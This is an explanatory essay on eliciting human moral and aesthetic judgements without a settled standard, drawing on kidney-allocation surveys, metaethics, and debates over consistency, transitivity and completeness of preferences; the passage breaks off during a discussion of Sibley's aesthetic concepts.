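# Eliciting human values when no moral standard is settled: reflective equilibrium, consistency conditions and idealised preferences

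## What it means to elicit a standard that is not yet settled

Elicitation means obtaining people's judgements or preferences by asking for them. Pollsters, hospital committees and psychologists do it, as do engineers who want a computer program to make choices that people would accept. Often someone can check the answers afterwards. If a thousand people guess the population of Peru, we can compare their guesses with a census. We can rarely check answers to moral and aesthetic questions this way. Should the only kidney available for transplant go to a 30-year-old who had five alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis, or to a 70-year-old who had one a month? Which is the better short poem about the death of a father, one in plain words and strict rhyme, or a looser one that is harder to follow but has a single image that readers remember for weeks?

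The *standard* for such a question is whatever makes one answer better than another. There is no agreed standard for the kidney or the poems, so it is hard to know what people's answers are evidence of. People may be reporting a standard that existed before anyone asked, and they may also be partly creating it by answering.

The kidney question comes from a survey in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020). The survey asked 289 people to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, past drinking and whether they had a skin cancer in remission. There were eight possible patients, and every respondent judged all 28 pairs. The young light drinker with no other illness won 94% of comparisons, and the old heavy drinker with a past cancer won 6.4%. The two patients described above, both otherwise healthy, fell in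 between, with 63.2% for the young heavy drinker and 56.1% for the old light drinker. These percentages combine each patient's contests with all seven rivals, so the team fitted a Bradley-Terry model to predict single contests. The model gives each patient a score, and the chance that a respondent picks patient A over patient B is a/(a + b), where a and b are their scores. The young heavy drinker's fitted score was 0.103 and the old light drinker's was 0.070, so the young heavy drinker should win about 60% of the contests between them.

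It is less clear what the 60% measures. Freedman and colleagues connect their method to research that treats voting as a way to estimate an underlying truth. But the arithmetic would also give 60% if there were no such truth and the figure only recorded how a crowd divides.

### Whether there is already an answer

A question is *determinate* if its answer is already fixed, whether or not anyone knows it. Suppose the kidney question is determinate, so that there is a fact about who should get the organ, just as there is a fact about who would live longer with it. People's answers are then estimates of that fact, each with some error. The standard is latent in their answers roughly as a room's temperature is latent in the readings of several bad thermometers. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the fact. Nobody has an answer key to count the matches against, but because there is a fact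 to match, it makes sense to look for indirect evidence of how often people are right.

Perhaps, though, the standard settles some cases and leaves others open, much as a man of two metres is clearly tall while one of 1.78 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. People's answers about which of two patients should get a kidney are consistent with this. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people about the same six pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On three pairs meant to be easy (in one, the first patient stood to gain 20 years of life and the second only 5), more than 99% of all choices favoured the same patient, and individuals almost never departed from their usual answer. Three harder pairs split the group, with majorities between 53% and 72%, and individuals gave their usual answer only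 86 to 88% of the time. People wavered most when the two patients' claims, as estimated from the respondents' other choices, were nearly equal.

These numbers measure agreement, between people and within one person over time, so they don't by themselves show whether a question has a determinate answer. A group can agree almost unanimously on something false, and a question that divides a group evenly may have an answer that half of it has missed. Boerstler and colleagues write of "true" preferences that unstable answers could fail to reveal, but they also allow that some respondents were indifferent between the two patients and picked either one on different days. If the standard really is open in places, people's answers implicitly contain verdicts on the clear cases and, for the rest, at most some limits on what could count as a reasonable answer. Accuracy then can't be measured across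 all cases. Suppose the standard settles 60 of 100 pairs of patients. A procedure that gets 57 of those right is 95% accurate on the settled pairs, but it has no accuracy, good or bad, on the other 40, because there is nothing for an answer to match. Even the 95% can be calculated only by someone who knows which 60 pairs are settled.

The remaining possibility is that asking the question helps to form the answer. A reader who has never compared the two poems may have no view on whether a memorable image outweighs a finished form until someone asks, and may then judge other poems by the answer they gave. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, saw something similar when they interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney allocation. Four changed their minds about which facts mattered while giving their reasons. One had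 said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant were irrelevant, but began to use them as a sign of quality of life when faced with two particular patients. The interviewers describe this as people constructing their preferences as they go. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Before their main survey, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people which patient characteristics an allocation policy should consider. Age came up 80 times, far more than anything else, but the instructions had given age as an example, which the team thinks probably raised the count.

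If asking does help to determine the answer, "latent" can only refer to the concerns, habits of comparison and half-formed reasons from which the person could build one answer or perhaps several. The answer given then can't be assessed for accuracy, because there was no earlier answer to compare it with, and comparing it with itself would always show a perfect match.

The interviews do not prove that this happened, since the participant who came round to working hours might equally have discovered something about quality of life that had mattered to them all along. Discovery and construction look the same to an observer, and possibly to the participant. Who should get the kidney is also a separate question from what a given respondent thinks about it. A respondent may have a definite opinion even when the moral question is open. So a survey might measure opinion very accurately, and a computer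 model might predict the respondent's next choice nine times in ten, without anyone having learned whether the choice is right.

### Tracking and constituting

The puzzle about what answers do is an old one. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious actions. They disagree about why. Socrates holds that the gods love an action because it is pious, Euthyphro that it is pious because they love it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out how the philosopher Crispin Wright generalised the dispute. Start from a statement that both sides accept:

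x is F if and only if S judges, under certain conditions, that x is F.

Here x is an object or action, F a quality and S a judge. The statement is symmetrical, and the argument is about which side explains the other, which Wright calls the order of determination. For shape, the left side explains the right, because a table is square whatever anyone thinks and a good observer detects that it is. For colour, the right side arguably explains the left, because a rose may be red only in the sense that normal observers in good light judge it red. Judgements of shape *track* the quality, while judgements of colour *constitute* it. The difference matters when designing an elicitation because a judgement that tracks a quality can be wrong even under the best conditions, while one that constitutes it can be wrong only if something is wrong with the conditions.

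Moral realism treats moral questions like questions about shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines it as the view that moral claims purport to report facts, that they are true if they get the facts right, and that some of them are true. Many realists add that these facts are independent of human thought and practice. If they are right, asking people who should receive a kidney can at best track the standard, and even a careful, consistent procedure with a unanimous result could give the kidney to the wrong patient. A realist about poetry would likewise say that the rhymed poem could be better even if every reader preferred the other. Realism does not make every question determinate, since a realist can accept that some patients have equal claims or that the facts do not settle who should receive the kidney.

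Constructivists hold that there are moral truths, but that they depend on what rational agents would agree to, or conclude, under specified conditions. John Rawls, the political philosopher who brought the term into moral theory, wrote in 1980 of people who choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* quotes him as denying that these people find out what the moral facts are, "as if there already were such facts". On his account, the facts are whatever follows from the principles they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) reports that Christine Korsgaard, another constructivist, says moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, whereas realists think procedures are correct because they track answers that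 exist independently of them.

A constructivist can call even a well-run survey mistaken. The procedure that constitutes the standard is an ideal one, and 289 people choosing between patients on a website are not carrying it out. Their answers are at best evidence of what the ideal procedure would yield, and they are mistaken if they depart from that procedure, not because they fail to match an independent fact. Constructivists also differ over whose reasoning counts. Sharon Street, in a definition Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, holds that something is a reason for a person if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. Two people who start from different values may then end with different reasons. Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who valued torture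 above everything else, might have no reason to stop. Korsgaard thinks that the requirements of rational agency would lead even him to ordinary morality.

Subjectivism holds that value comes from what individuals favour. David Sobel, who defends the view, says that what matters in some domain flows from a person's "not truth-assessable favoring attitudes" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), meaning states such as liking and wanting, which cannot themselves be true or false. The view is most natural in matters of taste. Sobel (2019), in *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*, begins with people who prefer one whisky to others or are more in the mood for jazz than for classical music, and whose preference gives them their reason to choose. In such cases the attitude constitutes the value, and the person's answer to an elicitation question tracks the attitude. If the person had no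 attitude until someone asked, answering may form one, and the elicitation then helps constitute the standard. Subjectivists also admit that actual attitudes can lead people astray. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail.

These positions overlap. Guardo, for example, classes Street's constructivism as subjectivist because it makes a person's reasons depend on what that person actually values.

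Both constructivists and subjectivists need to say which responses count, and Wright found a difficulty in doing so that also arises when selecting respondents. We can describe a good observer of colour without mentioning the colour of anything, as someone with normal eyesight who pays attention in daylight. Wright tried to give a similar description of a good judge of whether a remark by a man called Jones was culpably insensitive. The judge must know Jones's motives and the foreseeable consequences, make no factual or logical error, and pay full attention. Wright thought the judge must also be morally suitable, with the right principles or sentiments. But deciding who has those is already a moral question, so the condition relies on the standard that the judgements were supposed to supply. Wright concluded that moral qualities do not behave like colours. He also concluded that they do not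 behave like shapes, because they lack the causal connections that shapes have with other things. Defining the better poem as the one that good readers prefer risks a similar circularity if we then pick out the good readers by their taste in poems.

### Judgements, principles and how they hang together

One way round Wright's difficulty is to describe the conditions for a good judgement in non-moral terms. Rawls did roughly this with his idea of a *considered judgement*, which a person makes calmly, with relevant information, and without standing to gain or lose from the answer. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out, someone can satisfy all these conditions and still be confidently and grossly mistaken.

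A *judgement* is a view about what is so or what ought to be done, for instance that the younger patient should get the kidney. A *preference* is a favouring of one option over another, without any such claim. A woman can prefer that her brother get the kidney while judging that it should go to a stranger. Studies of elicitation often fail to distinguish the two, but the wording of the question can separate them. Although their title refers to preferences, Boerstler and colleagues took care to ask who *should* receive the kidney instead of whom the respondent would give it to. A person's *values* are the things they treat as mattering from case to case, such as years of life gained or fairness to those who have waited longest. A *principle* is a general claim meant to account for many judgements, for example that a kidney should always go to the patient who will gain the most years from it.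 Judgements can be general too, but a person actually holds them, whereas a principle is proposed to account for what the person holds and may do so poorly.

Judgements and principles are *consistent* if they do not conflict. Someone who ranks Ann above Ben, Ben above Carla and Carla above Ann on the same grounds is inconsistent, and an observer can see this without knowing who deserves the kidney. Judgements and principles are *coherent* if they also support and explain one another. Interviews by Keswani and colleagues suggest why the difference matters. Some participants counted past drinking against a patient because it predicted how well the patient would look after a new kidney, while others blamed the patient for having drunk. Both groups might choose a light drinker over a heavy one. But suppose another patient drank heavily for years, recovered, and is no more likely than anyone else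 to damage the new organ. The participants who blame patients for past drinking can still count it against this one. If a participant who claims to care only about outcomes also counts it, he has not strictly contradicted himself, since former drinkers might do worse for some unmentioned reason. But his principle does not explain the verdict, and nothing else he believes supports it.

Three methods build on these materials to work without an agreed standard. The first is to apply consistency conditions, which rule out sets of answers that cannot all be right, whatever the right answers may be. The second, which Rawls called the method of reflective equilibrium, is to revise judgements and principles in the light of each other until they agree. The third, idealisation, is to ask what a person would prefer under better conditions, such as full information and careful reflection. The philosopher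 David Enoch has challenged those who think that preferences create value to explain why they should look beyond people's actual preferences.

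## Consistency conditions and how much they rule out

Suppose a hospital committee member says that a kidney should go to Ann and not to Ben, and a minute later says that it should go to Ben and not to Ann. The answers alone show that something has gone wrong. But the consistency conditions that nobody disputes rule out very little, and the ones that rule out more depend on premises that some philosophers reject.

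### Contradictions and inferences

The committee member has broken the condition of non-contradiction, which forbids accepting both a claim and its denial. The usual defence of this condition is that the two can't both be true, so anyone who accepts both is wrong at least once. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, argues that the condition also binds people who think there are no moral truths, though they may feel that this defence doesn't apply to them. A man who has decided both to buy a suit and not to buy it has no policy he could carry out, because he will either buy it or not. His problem is more than a failure to meet an ideal of tidiness, which he could weigh against other things he cares about. Carlsmith thinks the same is true of someone who resolves always to give everyone equal consideration and also to be especially helpful to friends.

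The condition covers only answers that someone holds at the same time. Respondents in the study by Boerstler and colleagues who gave different answers in different sessions may have changed their minds in between, without ever holding contradictory views.

Closure under accepted inferences is a slightly stronger condition. Someone who accepts certain premises, and accepts that a conclusion follows from them, should either accept the conclusion or give something up. The condition covers only inferences the person accepts, because nobody can work out everything that follows from their beliefs. Without it, a committee member could hold that a kidney should always go to the patient who will gain the most years from it, agree that this patient is Ann, and still not agree that Ann should get the kidney. It would then be hard to see what holding the principle amounts to. Closure is less reliable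 when people are only fairly confident of the premises. Someone who is 90% sure of each of three premises may be as little as 70% sure that all three are true, and could reasonably doubt a conclusion that depends on all three.

Carlsmith gives a moral example with three claims:

1. It is wrong to let a nearby child drown in order to avoid ruining an expensive suit.
2. It is permissible to buy an expensive suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
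3. There is no morally significant difference between these cases.

Each claim is plausible at first sight, but they can't all be true. If letting the nearby child drown is wrong and the cases don't differ, then buying the suit is wrong too. A person can accept or not accept each claim, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sets of claims they might end up accepting. The contradiction excludes just one of the eight, the set that contains all three. (If we make people affirm or deny every claim, one more combination goes: that letting the nearby child drown is fine and buying the suit is wrong, although the cases don't differ. Nobody is tempted by that.)

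The remaining sets of claims include very different moralities. Someone who gives up the claim about buying suits may have to give away most of what they spend on luxuries. Someone who thinks the cases differ has to explain how, and distance alone may not seem enough. It is also consistent to conclude that we may let the nearby child drown. Almost everyone would call that the worst option, but there are no logical grounds for saying so. We say it because we are already much surer about the drowning child than about the other two claims.

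### Like cases and equivalent questions

The claim that the cases don't differ matters only because we expect like cases to get like verdicts. Philosophers name two versions of this idea. *Supervenience* means that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. *Universalisability* means that anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case must make the same judgement about every case that is like it in the relevant respects, whoever is involved. The usual defence is that moral verdicts rest on reasons, and a reason applies wherever the same facts recur. If Ann should get the kidney because she has waited longest, then Ben should get it when he has waited longest, even if the judge dislikes him.

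No two real patients are exactly alike, so supervenience alone almost never rules out a set of judgements about them. Universalisability can, but only after someone has decided which differences are relevant. For example, the eight patients in the survey by Freedman and colleagues differed in age, past drinking and past cancer. If we ask whether each patient should be on the waiting list at all, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of yes and no. If all three characteristics are relevant, no two patients are relevantly alike, and universalisability allows all 256 patterns. If past drinking is irrelevant, the patients fall into four matched pairs, both patients in a pair must get the same answer, and universalisability allows only 2⁴ = 16 patterns.

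So the same condition excludes 240 of the 256 patterns if drinking is judged irrelevant, and none otherwise. Whether drinking is relevant is a moral question, and the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed disagreed about it. An elicitor can ask respondents what they consider relevant and test their answers against that, though respondents may change their view when they see what it implies. Or the elicitor can decide what is relevant, but then respondents who fail the test may only disagree with the elicitor about relevance.

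Invariance, which requires people to give the same answer when a question is put in equivalent words or in a different order, has a similar problem. The usual defence is that redescribing a thing doesn't change it. A transplant policy that saves nine patients in ten also loses one in ten, so a committee that approves it under one description and rejects it under the other has contradicted itself. Experiments have found that people often give inconsistent answers of this kind. But somebody has to decide which questions are equivalent, and it is easy to mistake a question about who should get the kidney for one about whom the respondent would give it to. Order effects can also be legitimate. If thinking about the drowning child first reminds people of a reason they would otherwise have missed, their later answer about the suit may be better.

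### The holiday cycle and the money pump

Transitivity is the condition that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Applied to preferences, it means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. One defence is that "better" just means "having more goodness", and "more" is transitive. The best-known defence for preferences is that someone who violates transitivity can be led to lose money through a series of trades.

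Suppose a woman prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She has a ticket to New York. A travel agent offers to swap it for a ticket to Los Angeles if she adds $20. She prefers Los Angeles, so she pays. For another $20 he swaps Los Angeles for San Francisco, and for another $20 San Francisco for New York. She now has the ticket she started with and $60 less, and the agent can offer the same trades again. Philosophers call her a money pump. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the argument to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes.

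A woman who foresaw the offers could avoid the loss. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson works through a version in which only the last swap costs anything and she knows the whole sequence in advance. She can reason backwards from the end. If she held the San Francisco ticket, she would pay to exchange it for New York. Accepting San Francisco would therefore leave her with New York minus the fee, which she likes less than Los Angeles. So she swaps New York for Los Angeles, refuses San Francisco and loses nothing.

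But Gustafsson also has a scheme that works on people with foresight. The agent begins by offering to leave the woman alone with her New York ticket for a small fee. If she refuses, he will offer her San Francisco in exchange for New York, and if she refuses that as well, Los Angeles in exchange for New York. Accepting any offer ends the business. She again reasons backwards:

- At the last offer she would take Los Angeles, since she prefers it to New York.
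- At the offer before that, refusing would get her Los Angeles, so her real choice would be between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and she would take San Francisco.
- At the opening offer, refusing would get her San Francisco. She prefers New York to San Francisco even after the small fee, so she pays.

She could have kept the New York ticket for nothing by refusing all three offers.

This argument assumes that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the person can still get from there. In Carlsmith's imagined dialogue, a speaker with cyclic preferences gives the natural reply, which is to pick one option, make a plan to get it and stick to the plan. Gustafsson rejects this sort of resoluteness, and also holds that the chance of meeting such a travel agent doesn't matter, because whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on luck. Carlsmith's speaker instead estimates how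 much the cycle is likely to cost over a lifetime, and isn't worried.

Carlsmith used to like the money-pump argument and now likes it less, chiefly because removing a cycle means giving up a preference. The woman can break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences, but each reversal gives a different ranking. New York comes top if she reverses her preference for Los Angeles over New York, San Francisco if she reverses New York over San Francisco, and Los Angeles if she reverses San Francisco over Los Angeles. She really held all three preferences, and she may care about each of them more than about $60. The money gives her some reason to stop trading in circles, but no reason to prefer one city to another.

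She could also deny that she has a cycle. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Perhaps this person thinks that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. Then staying at home counts as two different outcomes, and there is no cycle. But if people may split outcomes whenever they like, nobody ever violates transitivity. Gustafsson proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. This rules out splitting outcomes at will, but we can apply it only if we already know which differences it is rational to care about. Applying transitivity therefore requires a judgement of relevance, just as applying "like cases alike" does.

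### What transitivity leaves open

We can count how much transitivity excludes. Someone who compares n options two at a time, and must pick a winner each time, answers n(n − 1)/2 questions. Each question has two possible answers, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) patterns of answers. A pattern is transitive if and only if it matches a ranking of all the options, so n! patterns (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) are transitive. With three options, 6 of the 8 patterns are transitive. The other two are the holiday cycle and its reverse.

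| Options | Pairs to judge | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Bits the person must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 2.6 of 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 4.6 of 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 6.9 of 10 |
| 8 | 28 | 268,435,456 | 40,320 | 15.3 of 28 |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Singling out one of 120 equally likely rankings takes log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. Ten free answers would carry ten bits, so transitivity removes the need for about 3.1 bits, and the person must still supply the other 6.9. Six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 64 cases, so six questions won't always be enough to find which of the 120 possible rankings of five options someone holds. Seven are enough if the questioner chooses them well.

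The bottom row has the same number of options as the kidney survey. In that row, transitivity excludes more than 99.98% of the possible patterns, but 40,320 rankings remain, and more than half of the information still has to come from the respondents.

Taken together, the remaining rankings don't favour any patient over another either. Reversing every answer in a transitive set produces another transitive set. For example, the ranking A, B, C becomes C, B, A. The possible rankings therefore come in opposite pairs, so for any two patients, exactly half of the rankings put the first above the second.

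A respondent to the kidney survey who completely reversed a settled ranking like the crowd's would favour the old heavy drinker with a past cancer over everyone else, but his preferences would be as transitive as before. He would still treat like cases alike, because patients who used to get the same verdict still would, and his answers would be no more sensitive to wording. If he also swapped "better" and "worse" in his principles, he could draw inferences from them without contradicting himself. A person who consistently thinks suffering good and happiness bad would also pass these tests.

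To rule out the inverted ranking, we need at least one moral judgement that we trust for reasons other than consistency. A single judgement comparing two options eliminates either a ranking or its inverse in every case, which leaves 60 of the 120 possible rankings of five options. If we trust that A is better than B and that B is better than C, transitivity lets us infer that A is better than C without asking. But if we trust a wrong judgement, transitivity will also spread that mistake to other comparisons.

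### Is "better than" really transitive?

The argument so far has assumed that moral judgements should be transitive. A lot can depend on this assumption, as Carlsmith illustrates with an argument about lizards. It starts with a utopia of 100 people whose lives are superb, say at level 99 on a scale of well-being. The first change improves all their lives to 100 and adds, in a distant part of the galaxy, a million lizards whose lives are barely worth living, at level 1. This seems better, since everyone in the utopia gains and the lizards' lives are worth having. The second change brings every human and lizard to level 2. This also seems better, since total well-being rises from 1,010,000 to 2,000,200, the average roughly doubles, and inequality disappears. By transitivity, a world in which every life is barely worth living is better than the original utopia. Philosophers call this the Repugnant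 Conclusion.

Carlsmith discusses the response of the blogger Scott Alexander, who would keep a world of five billion blissfully happy people and, if his axioms forbade it, switch to different axioms. Alexander is entitled to switch, but he must do so, because he can't rank the utopia highest while also accepting transitivity and both steps of the argument that led away from it.

Some philosophers would give up transitivity. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, offers a counterexample involving one person's headaches. The first is five minutes of agonising migraine. Each later headache is slightly milder but lasts about twice as long, until, after eight steps, the pain lasts a whole day and is only slightly worse than being unconscious. Rachels judges each headache worse than the one before it. Yet the mild day-long headache doesn't seem worse than five minutes of agony, and most of the migraine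 sufferers he talked to preferred it. To keep other considerations out, he stipulates that the person spends the rest of the day unconscious, or no better or worse off than if they were, and that dread makes no difference.

Larry Temkin, another critic of transitivity, has a similar sequence that runs from two years of excruciating torture to a very long life with an annoying hangnail. In a passage quoted in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, he holds that the hangnail would be preferable however long the life lasted. One explanation is that different things matter in different comparisons. Neighbouring headaches are so similar in intensity that duration decides the comparison, while the difference in intensity between the two ends of the sequence outweighs everything else. Rachels makes this point in a journal article by saying that pains of enormously different intensity differ in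 kind. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, replies that this sort of explanation gives intransitivity very limited support. Even if a thing's value does depend on what we compare it with, that does not settle whether the comparisons form a cycle.

A defender of transitivity might say that we can't imagine how much mild pain adds up to over a very long time. Rachels tests this on a longer sequence, which runs from one year of agony to 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Suppose that a million years of mild pain is worse than three seconds of agony, and that a period of pain is exactly as bad as its parts added together. A year contains about ten million three-second stretches, so about ten trillion years of mild pain must be worse than a year of agony, and 10⁵⁰ years must be worse still. Rachels finds it too hard to say whether the million years are worse than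 the three seconds, but is confident that the parts add up and that the year of agony is worse than the 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain, and so rejects the claim about the three seconds. Someone who felt surer of that claim could use the same inconsistency to conclude that the 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain are worse than the year of agony.

Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, has a stronger objection. He starts with a life that has one year of agony and enough ecstasy, say three years, to make it neutral overall. In each later life the pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long, and the ecstasy stays the same. By the reasoning behind the original example, each life is worse than the one before. The fourth, with eight years of severe pain, is surely bad. Anything worse than something bad must also be bad, so every later life is bad, including the last, which has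 33 million years of mild discomfort. If, as the critics of transitivity think, a year of agony is worse than any amount of mild discomfort, then the first life is worse than the last. The first life must then be bad too, but Nebel stipulated that it was neutral. A critic of transitivity would have to say that something can be worse than a bad thing without being bad, or that nothing is good or bad.

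Carlsmith presses the point with lotteries. Suppose apples are better than oranges, oranges than pears, pears than grapes, and grapes than apples. One lottery gives an even chance of an apple or a pear, another an even chance of an orange or a grape. The first seems better, because apples beat oranges and pears beat grapes. But the second seems better too, because grapes beat apples and oranges beat pears. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, agrees that two things can't each be better than the other. So anyone who accepts the cycle has to give up the very plausible rule that one lottery is better than another if each of its prizes can be paired with a different, equally likely and worse prize in the other.

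These are serious drawbacks, and they make it more likely that at least one of the judgements in the headache case is mistaken. Philosophers disagree about where the mistake lies. Voorhoeve, in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity of "better than"*, attributes it to a mental short cut. When two pains are nearly equal in intensity, people tend to ignore the difference and compare only how long they last, but a small difference ignored 25 times may add up to a large one. Others suspect that the case resembles the old puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Rachels replies that every step in his example makes the pain worse, whereas removing a grain makes no difference. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, grants that the two arguments differ in form but thinks that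 vagueness may often be the best diagnosis anyway. For the version about populations, Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that some members of the sequence are only "almost better" than their neighbours, a relation that, unlike "better", can form a cycle.

An elicitor cannot tell from any of these diagnoses which answer in a cycle to change, and Nebel is unsure which of the judgements in the original example to reject. Rachels would keep transitivity as a rule of thumb because exceptions are rare. Both sides could therefore agree to treat a cycle as a reason to ask again. They would disagree if the respondent stood by all the answers after careful thought.

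### Must every pair have a ranking?

The counts in the table are for respondents who always pick a winner. An extra condition, completeness, requires that for any two options, either one is better than the other or they are equally good. This differs from transitivity, because a person can fail to rank some pairs without ever preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

The main argument against completeness uses small improvements. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks us to imagine a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, chosen so that neither seems better than the other. If the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000, the legal career becomes slightly better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been exactly equal, any improvement to one should have made it better than the other. So they weren't equal, and neither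 was better.

We can run the same test on patients. Suppose Ann has waited longest for a kidney, Ben would gain the most years from it, and a respondent thinks neither has the stronger claim. We then add one month to Ann's expected gain. If the respondent agrees that this strengthens Ann's claim but still thinks it isn't stronger than Ben's, the two claims were not equal to begin with.

One objection is that one career or patient really is the better choice and we just can't tell which. Chang answers with the example of someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about their own taste the drinker could be missing. The example is less helpful for moral questions such as who should get a kidney,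 because if moral realists are right, a respondent has no special authority over the answer and may simply have missed it. Chang replies that long and careful comparison can give us positive evidence that neither option is better, which is more than failing to find a winner. This evidence makes the verdict reasonable, but not certain.

Chang argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. Suppose that Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and that they weren't equally creative. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, because Mozart was certainly more creative. If we improved Talentlessi in tiny steps, one respect at a time, until he was as good as Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that any single step could make a comparable pair incomparable. So Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable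 too, and Chang says that they are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

Chang accepts that the argument fails in some settings. Suppose we can't weigh one person's well-being against another's, and judge a situation better only if someone gains and nobody loses. In one situation you are at 10 and I am at 9, and in a second you are at 9 and I am at 10, so we can't compare them. But if we raise you from 9 to 10 in the second situation, it becomes better than the first, so one small step turns an incomparable pair into a comparable one. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that no argument of this kind can work. If "comparable" is vague, the argument is probably another version of the puzzle of the heap, and if it is precise, the claim that no tiny step makes a difference assumes what Chang set out to prove.

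The small-improvement argument against completeness doesn't depend on whether we call the two careers on a par or incomparable. The money-pump argument for completeness is weaker than the one for transitivity. Someone who can't rank an apple against an orange might swap the apple for the orange, and then the orange for a slightly worse apple. She ends up with less than she started with, but her preferences didn't require her to make both swaps. Gustafsson argues that since each swap looks permissible and the pair of swaps is irrational, the fault must lie in her preferences. But she could instead keep her preferences and refuse the second swap because she remembers starting with a better apple.

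Transitivity rules out fewer patterns of answers when completeness is dropped. If respondents comparing three options in pairs can answer "neither" as well as pick a winner, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible patterns. Only 13 of them are consistent if "neither" always means "equally good", but 19 are if it can also mean that the options are on a par or incomparable. In each of the six extra patterns, one option is better than another and the third is neither better nor worse than either of them, as with the two legal careers and the philosophical one.

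A survey that makes people pick one of two patients can't detect any of this. To find out whether respondents who waver are indifferent, an elicitor could make one patient's case slightly stronger and ask again. Indifferent respondents should now settle on that patient, while those who found the two on a par, couldn't compare them, or didn't know would go on wavering.

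## Whether aesthetic judgements obey the same conditions

The main defences of the consistency conditions appeal to how people act. The man with the suit can't both buy it and not buy it, and the travel agent can take money only from someone who trades. A reader who compares two poems about the death of a father need not act on the comparison, so it is less clear which conditions apply to it.

One condition, supervenience, seems to hold for aesthetic judgements too. If two copies of a poem have the same words in the same layout, it would be odd to call one moving and the other flat. As before, we need to be careful about which differences count. Someone may admire a painting more than a perfect forgery of it because the painter invented the style and the forger only copied it. For that person, a picture's history is a relevant difference. Even if everyone accepts the condition, it covers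 only duplicates. An elicitor would get far more use from a principle for inferring a verdict on one poem from a verdict on a different poem, but several philosophers have denied that any such principles exist.

### Critics without a policy

Stuart Hampshire argued in "Logic and Appreciation" that critics don't need general principles. *Comparisons in Art are Odious* (Cameron, 2016) quotes the essay at length. Hampshire's moral agents face predicaments that they did not choose and that other people share. A committee with one kidney and two patients is in this position. It must give the kidney to somebody, and anyone who condemns its decision should be ready to say what it ought to have done instead. Another kidney will arrive next month, so a policy is useful. But nobody has to write a poem, and a reader who rejects one doesn't have to say what the poet should have written. Hampshire writes,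 "One does not need a formula or a recipe unless one needs repetitions." He thinks that a critic who finds good features in one work and then praises other works for having them has stopped looking at the particular work.

Cameron objects that calling a work original already compares it with earlier ones, and that critics should tell us whether a new novel is any good. A stronger reply is that some people face repeated choices about art. A jury that must give one prize to one of two poems is in much the same position as the committee, and it will have to choose again next year. An elicitor who asks which poem is better puts the respondent in that position too.

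Still, the jury may need only a fair procedure and a decision, not a rule for how much rhyme is worth. So Hampshire may be right that critics don't need a policy, but it doesn't follow that they can contradict themselves. If a reviewer calls one poem both better and worse than its rival, readers don't learn what to look for in either.

### Why a description doesn't settle the verdict

Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) gives a more detailed reason to doubt that verdicts carry over. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can point out that a vase is pale pink or that a poem has a regular metre, but it takes taste to notice that the vase is delicate or the poem tightly knit. Sibley accepts that these aesthetic qualities depend on the plainer features, but denies that any list of plain features is enough to establish that an aesthetic quality is present.

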